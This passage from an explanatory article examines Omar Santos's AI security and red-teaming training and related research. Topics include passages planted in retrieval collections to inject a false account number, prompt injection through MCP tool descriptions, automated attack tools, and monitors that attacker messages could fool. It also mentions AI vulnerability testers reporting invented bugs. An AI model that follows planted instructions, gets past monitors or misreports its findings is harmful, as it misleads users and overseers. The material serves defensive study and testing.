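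Two of the detectors measured the gaps between the similarity scores, or their spread. Dahal and Xiong set them to raise false alarms on about 1% of ordinary questions. Each caught 59 of the 60 replies containing the wrong answer when one passage was planted, but none of the 96 when five were. A single planted passage probably stands out because its score differs from those of the genuine passages, but when planted passages fill all five places, there may be no genuine ones to compare them with. On Natural Questions, the detectors caught only about half of the bad replies with one planted passage, and 1 of 92 with five.

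Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence made the results worse. With one planted passage, clear endorsements on HotpotQA rose from 35% to 61%. A defence adapted from TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and compares the rest with the model's internal knowledge, reduced them to 11%. However, the judge couldn't tell whether 147 of the defended system's 200 answers to ordinary HotpotQA questions were correct, so the defence may have made the system less useful.

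The white paper's controls would have only partly stopped this attack. Validation could easily miss a planted passage, which can be ordinary prose containing a false claim. Detecting anomalies in documents as they arrive might work better than detecting them in search results, but Dahal and Xiong didn't test that. Limiting who can add documents seems more promising. It would keep an outside fraudster away from a collection that only the finance team can edit, but it wouldn't help much if the collection also included public web pages or customers' emails. For those, a company could cap the number of passages the assistant takes from any one source, so an attacker would need several sources to fill all five places.

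### Prompts, caches and logs

In his post on Cisco's blog, Santos also covers the software around the model, such as LangChain. Because LangChain can call outside services, he advises developers to encrypt those connections and never to write API keys into their code. He also recommends tools that monitor prompts and answers for problems such as personal data and prompt injection, and two of the products he names are Cisco's. A planted document could also contain a prompt injection.

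A cache stores earlier answers and reuses them when someone asks the same or a similar question. Santos worries that it will serve outdated or irrelevant answers, but it can also bypass the role filter. If a director asks about the cleaning supplier and the assistant answers from the memo, the system could later give the cached answer to the employee in accounts without running a search. Keeping a separate cache for each set of permissions would prevent this.

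Logs can expose the same information. Cisco's white paper recommends data masking and secure logging. In his December 2023 post on Cisco's blog, Santos passed on British and American advice to treat AI logs as confidential. Chibueze and Goriola found in early testing that their detailed logs exposed more than they had intended, so they removed sensitive prompts and responses.

But investigators need that detail. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends recording prompts, answers and the documents the system retrieved. Santos co-chairs CoSAI but isn't among the framework's named editors. One compromise would be to put only document identifiers in the everyday log and keep the full text in a separate store that few people can open.

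If somebody pays the fraudster, an investigator can use these records to find the page that the assistant's answer came from. Following CoSAI's advice, the company would preserve a copy of the vector database as evidence, quarantine the source of the page, remove the false data and rebuild the affected embeddings. It would also have to clear any cached answers and warn everyone who had received the wrong account number. This is usually much easier than repairing a model trained on poisoned data, because the false account number is in a page that the company can delete.

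## How he teaches red teaming, and where it fits in securing an AI system

A company that has limited what its assistant can read and send still needs to test whether the limits work. Santos teaches people to do this by attacking the system themselves. He teaches it mainly in his live training *AI Security and Red Teaming (Hacking with AI)*.

### Red teaming, penetration testing and benchmarks

A penetration tester searches an agreed set of systems for weaknesses and proves each one by exploiting it. A red team starts from an adversary's goal, such as stealing customer records, and looks for any permitted route to it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) explains that in ordinary cybersecurity the route might include phishing or getting into the building. A benchmark gives every model the same questions and compares the scores. That helps a company choose a model,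 but unlike a real attacker, a benchmark doesn't change its questions in response to the answers.

People use the terms "penetration testing" and "red teaming" more loosely with AI. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (2025) treats them as separate techniques, while SecurityBrief describes automated red teaming as automated penetration testing. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares typing prompts into a chatbot to stress testing rather than to a cybersecurity red team's work. Santos doesn't draw a firm line between the two in his syllabus, where a single item covers writing both kinds of report.

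Testers have to repeat each attack on a language model and count the successes, because a single refusal proves very little. The model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth, whereas an input that gets a penetration tester past a login page will usually work again. The security firm NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) gives the model's non-determinism as one reason penetration testing methods don't carry over.

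### Three 50-minute segments

Santos begins the training by explaining how people attack models, agents and MCP servers. The first segment also covers the OWASP list for language models, MAESTRO and weaknesses in multi-agent systems. It introduces algorithmic red teaming, in which software generates, sends and scores large numbers of attacks.

The second segment adds the OWASP list for agents, then covers testing tools and demonstrates attacks. In the third, students attack MCP implementations and use AI coding agents to automate repetitive tests, collect evidence and write reports.

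Santos lists hallucinations as an attack technique, alongside prompt injection and the confused deputy. This is a little odd, since by his own 2023 definitions an invented answer is usually only a functional bug. But an attacker can exploit a predictable hallucination, as in OWASP's example of a code library that doesn't exist.

The schedule lists six testing tools and eight coding agents, so each would get less than four minutes even if Santos spent the whole second segment on them. Students probably leave knowing what each tool is for and have to learn to use it afterwards in the practice environment.

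### What the tools do

Garak, from the chip company NVIDIA, works like a vulnerability scanner. It sends a model a library of prepared attacks, checks the replies for signs that an attack worked, and reports how often each kind succeeded. With Microsoft's PyRIT, the tester assembles the test by choosing a target and an objective, then combining methods of rewriting prompts with methods of scoring replies. PyRIT can also hold a conversation in which each message depends on the last reply, so it can find weaknesses that appear only after several turns.

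Such frameworks now offer hundreds of ways to rewrite and score prompts, more than any one tester can track, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. Testers have started stating an objective in ordinary language and letting an AI agent select the attacks, run them and write up the findings. Students could use the coding agents in Santos's training this way.

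The two scanners examine the connections around a model. An MCP scanner checks a server's tools and their descriptions for hidden instructions and other threats. Cisco's *Security for AI* (2025) recommends scanning servers so a company can block unsafe ones before they affect operations. An A2A scanner does a similar job for Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents find and message one another. Each agent publishes a "card" describing what it can do, and a malicious agent could use a misleading card to get work it shouldn't. A clean scan doesn't rule out attacks like the one through GitHub's MCP server, which was working as designed.

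Cisco sells AI red teaming as part of its AI Defense product. Chang and Varakantam (2026), in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*, describe two versions. The standard version runs thousands of common tests in minutes. In the adaptive version, the customer explains in plain language what to test for. The software analyzes the target, writes attacks tailored to it, and uses the replies to refine them or change tactics. Cisco is adding Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to help plan and write these attacks. Customers can only use it on systems they have permission to test, and Cisco ties each test to a named operator.

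AI Defense also provides guardrails against the problems its tests find, so Cisco has a commercial interest in persuading companies to test. This interest affects the training less than it could, because garak and PyRIT are free and come from other companies. The MCP Scanner is probably Cisco's own, since AI CERTs lists a tool of that name among Cisco's products.

### One round of testing

The topics in Santos's syllabus imply a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again, though the syllabus doesn't set out a procedure. Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers questions about orders and issues refunds. The shop's red team chooses the whole agent, with its tools connected, as the target, and a stranger who wants another customer's home address as the threat. The team makes a copy of the system with fictional customers, so a successful attack won't harm anyone.

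Software then makes 1,000 attempts, using 20 methods 50 times each. Another language model scores the replies and flags 15 that seem to disclose an address. A tester checks these against the database and finds that the agent made up three of the addresses, which leaves 12 confirmed leaks. The tester should also read a sample of the replies that the scorer did not flag, because the scorer could have missed an address that the agent gave away in pieces.

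A useful report would let somebody else repeat the test. It would include the conversations, the model version, the number of attempts with each method and a record of what the agent's tools did. A coding agent can gather most of this and draft the report, but a person should check the draft against the logs.

The shop changes its order system so that the agent can only look up the logged-in customer. The team then repeats the old attacks and adds new ones, in case the fix only stops the attacks already tried. Majumdar and colleagues also want teams to check that a fix hasn't caused new problems. Here, the agent might have stopped telling customers where their own parcel is going.

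### Reading the success rate

Before the fix, 12 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, a rate of 1.2%. A manager could easily take a pass rate of 98.8% as good news. But an attacker only needs to succeed once. If every attempt has a 1.2% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70, or about 70%.

After 249 attempts it passes 95%.

The 1.2% is also an estimate. By the usual 95% standard, 12 successes in 1,000 attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 0.6% to 2.1%. Over 100 attempts, an attacker would then have between a 45% and an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Even if a test of 1,000 attempts produces no successes, the true rate could plausibly be 0.3%, which would give the attacker about a 26% chance over 100 attempts.

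Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose all 12 leaks came from one of the 20 methods, which worked 12 times out of 50, or 24% of the time. The overall rate is still 1.2%, but the attacker's chances now depend on how they divide their attempts among the methods.

| What the attacker does | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Makes 100 independent attempts at 1.2% each | 70% |
| Tries each of the 20 methods five times | 75% |
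| Picks one method at random and uses it 100 times | 5% |
| Knows which method works and uses it 10 times | 94% |

For this reason the report should give a separate rate for each method. The shop also needs to know how many attempts an attacker would get. If it locked accounts after five suspicious messages, an attacker with a 1.2% chance on each independent attempt would succeed at least once only about 6% of the time. The lock would do little against someone who already knew the working method, because with a 24% chance on each attempt, they would succeed at least once about 75% of the time.

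These figures don't measure harm. If the shop's agent leaked one address in 1,000 attempts, that could do more harm than 100 rude replies.

### What follows a finding

Santos promises in his syllabus to teach red teaming "across the entire AI lifecycle", but he doesn't list the stages there. In his December 2023 post on Cisco's blog, he described the lifecycle as a repeating process in which developers design and train a model, put it into use, keep assessing its performance and security, and update it. Even if nobody changes a model, it can get worse as the data it receives drifts away from its training data, so a red team's results can go out of date.

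When a red team finds a problem, Santos wants the team to diagnose the cause before choosing a remedy. The cause might be poisoned training data, a flaw in the model's architecture, or a vulnerability to inputs an attacker crafted to mislead the model. He warned that such investigations need specialised tools and asked whether organisations had them.

Cleaning poisoned data and rechecking its sources doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Fine-tuning the model on a smaller, cleaner dataset might repair it, and costs much less than retraining from scratch. An architectural flaw may require changes to the model's structure. Santos reserves full retraining for cases where smaller repairs have failed or the model's integrity is fundamentally compromised.

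Only whoever trains the model can apply most of these remedies. The shop, like most companies, would probably rent a model from a supplier, and its leak came from the access it gave the agent. Santos covered that side of the problem only briefly in 2023, when he advised companies to secure the APIs and vector databases around a model. In his newer training, he spends much more time on the systems around the model.

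In the same post, Santos predicted monitoring models that would continuously audit another system's outputs, flag unusual behaviour and learn from attempted attacks. In the shop, such a model might flag an account that asks about dozens of addresses. But if the monitor reads the attacker's messages, the tricks that work on the agent could also work on it, so the red team should attack the monitor as well.

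### Talks on standards and agents

Santos's conference appearances in 2025 were mostly about AI security more broadly. CoSAI (2025) announced that he would cover good practice in AI operations, model development and agent security on 25 March, at AI Cyber Day in the EU Cyber Acts Conference. On 29 April, CoSAI had him on a panel at the RSA Conference, a large security industry event. According to RSAC's *Building Secure AI*, the panel discussed how open-source communities, standards and policy could help secure AI.

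Santos discussed his views on agents more fully in *Siloed Security?*, a 56-minute UX Magazine podcast episode published on 16 November 2025. According to co-host Josh Tyson's summary, Santos argues against leaving security to a separate department. Because agents now write software on demand, he wants security present throughout, with constant human oversight and simulations of what an agent's actions might cause. UX Magazine also reports that he expects companies to build security into agent runtime environments, the software in which agents run. The episode's sponsor, OneReach.ai, sells such an environment and employs Tyson, which may have influenced what his summary emphasises.

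Simulation could catch some problems a red team didn't think to test for. Before the shop's agent issued a large refund, for example, the runtime could simulate the effect on the customer's account and send anything unusual to a member of staff. That would also make human oversight more practical, since nobody can watch every refund in a busy shop.

### Checking what AI testers report

An AI agent that looks for weaknesses can report ones that don't exist. Santos addresses this problem in the Foundry Security Spec, which Cisco released in May 2026 (Tarre, *Cisco open-sources Foundry Security Spec for AI testing*, 2026). Foundry is a design for a team of AI agents that examines software for vulnerabilities, not a method for red teaming models. The shop could use it to find flaws in its order system's code, but not to measure how often its agent leaks addresses.

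In Cisco's *An Open Specification for Agentic Security Evaluation*, Santos writes that when a security team gives a model some code and asks for the bugs, the model usually produces a mass of findings, some sharp and some invented, and the team can't tell what was missed or when the work is finished. Foundry divides the work among eight core roles. A Detector looks for flaws, and a separate Validator checks them, a stage Techzine describes as a filter for false positives. The separation makes sense because a model that has just reported a bug may repeat the same reasoning when asked to check it.

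A third role, the Coverage-Guide, deals with what the agents haven't examined yet. The evaluation ends only when the agents have covered as much of the software as the operator required and further searching no longer finds enough to justify its cost. Requiring both conditions keeps the agents from stopping while they are still finding serious bugs, or giving up after an unproductive stretch before they have covered enough of the code.

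Santos also assumes that the model will sometimes try to do something it shouldn't. Foundry therefore puts its safety limits in the surrounding system instead of the prompt, and he wants people to make the final security decisions. The specification has eleven fixed principles, and he traces each to a failure in Cisco's own use of such systems.

Cisco reports that it used this approach to scan 1.8 billion lines of code in eight weeks, and that the same work would have taken its research team eight years. It puts the false positive rate below 3% after checks by both AI and people. That is impressive compared with older scanning tools, which Cisco says often gave one useful finding in 10,000 warnings. But a low false positive rate only means that most of the reported bugs were real. It doesn't measure how many bugs the agents missed, and Cisco gives no figure for that.

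Separate validation works equally well in red teaming, where it would catch the shop agent's three made-up addresses. Coverage is much harder to measure for an agent than for a program with a countable number of functions, because people can hold an unlimited number of conversations with an agent. The shop could instead count combinations of tools, threats and attack methods. With four tools, five threats and 20 methods, it would have 400 combinations to test. Even if it tested them all, it could still miss a method nobody had thought of.

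### The case against a narrow practice

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has become too narrow. They trace red teaming to Prussian war games and to American military teams that challenged plans and assumptions. They think companies have reduced it to attacking models they have already built. They would keep testing models this way, but also red team the whole system at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, for instance, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. At retirement, it would examine what happens to old logs and to the people who relied on the system. They also want to include policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the relevant field.

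Santos's training addresses the technical half of this criticism fairly well. It covers MCP servers and groups of agents, including attacks such as the confused deputy that depend on how the parts connect. This matches Majumdar and colleagues' call for red teams to look for weaknesses that appear only when agents interact.

He covers the lifecycle in less depth. One item in the schedule mentions it, and almost everywhere else he assumes there is already a system to attack. He aims the training mainly at security staff, developers and engineers, who could easily miss harms that involve no adversary. For example, attempts to steal addresses wouldn't reveal whether the shop's agent refuses refunds more often to people who write poor English.

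He deals with some of these matters outside the red teaming course. His course with Radanliev covers ethics and law, and in December 2025 he published a four-phase method for using CoSAI's map of AI risks, organised around people's roles.

It may be reasonable for Santos to leave out the broader kind of red teaming that Majumdar and colleagues propose. Their definition includes design reviews, data governance and record keeping, which many companies already assign to other people. They offer no experiment or case study showing that their version finds more problems, and they acknowledge that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to AI as well as they assume. Santos can probably teach more in two and a half hours by concentrating on attacks.

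Still, their questions about design could have helped the shop before anyone built the agent. Somebody might have asked why it needed to look up any customer other than the one it was talking to. The shop could then have restricted those lookups from the start, and the red team could have spent its 1,000 attempts on something else.
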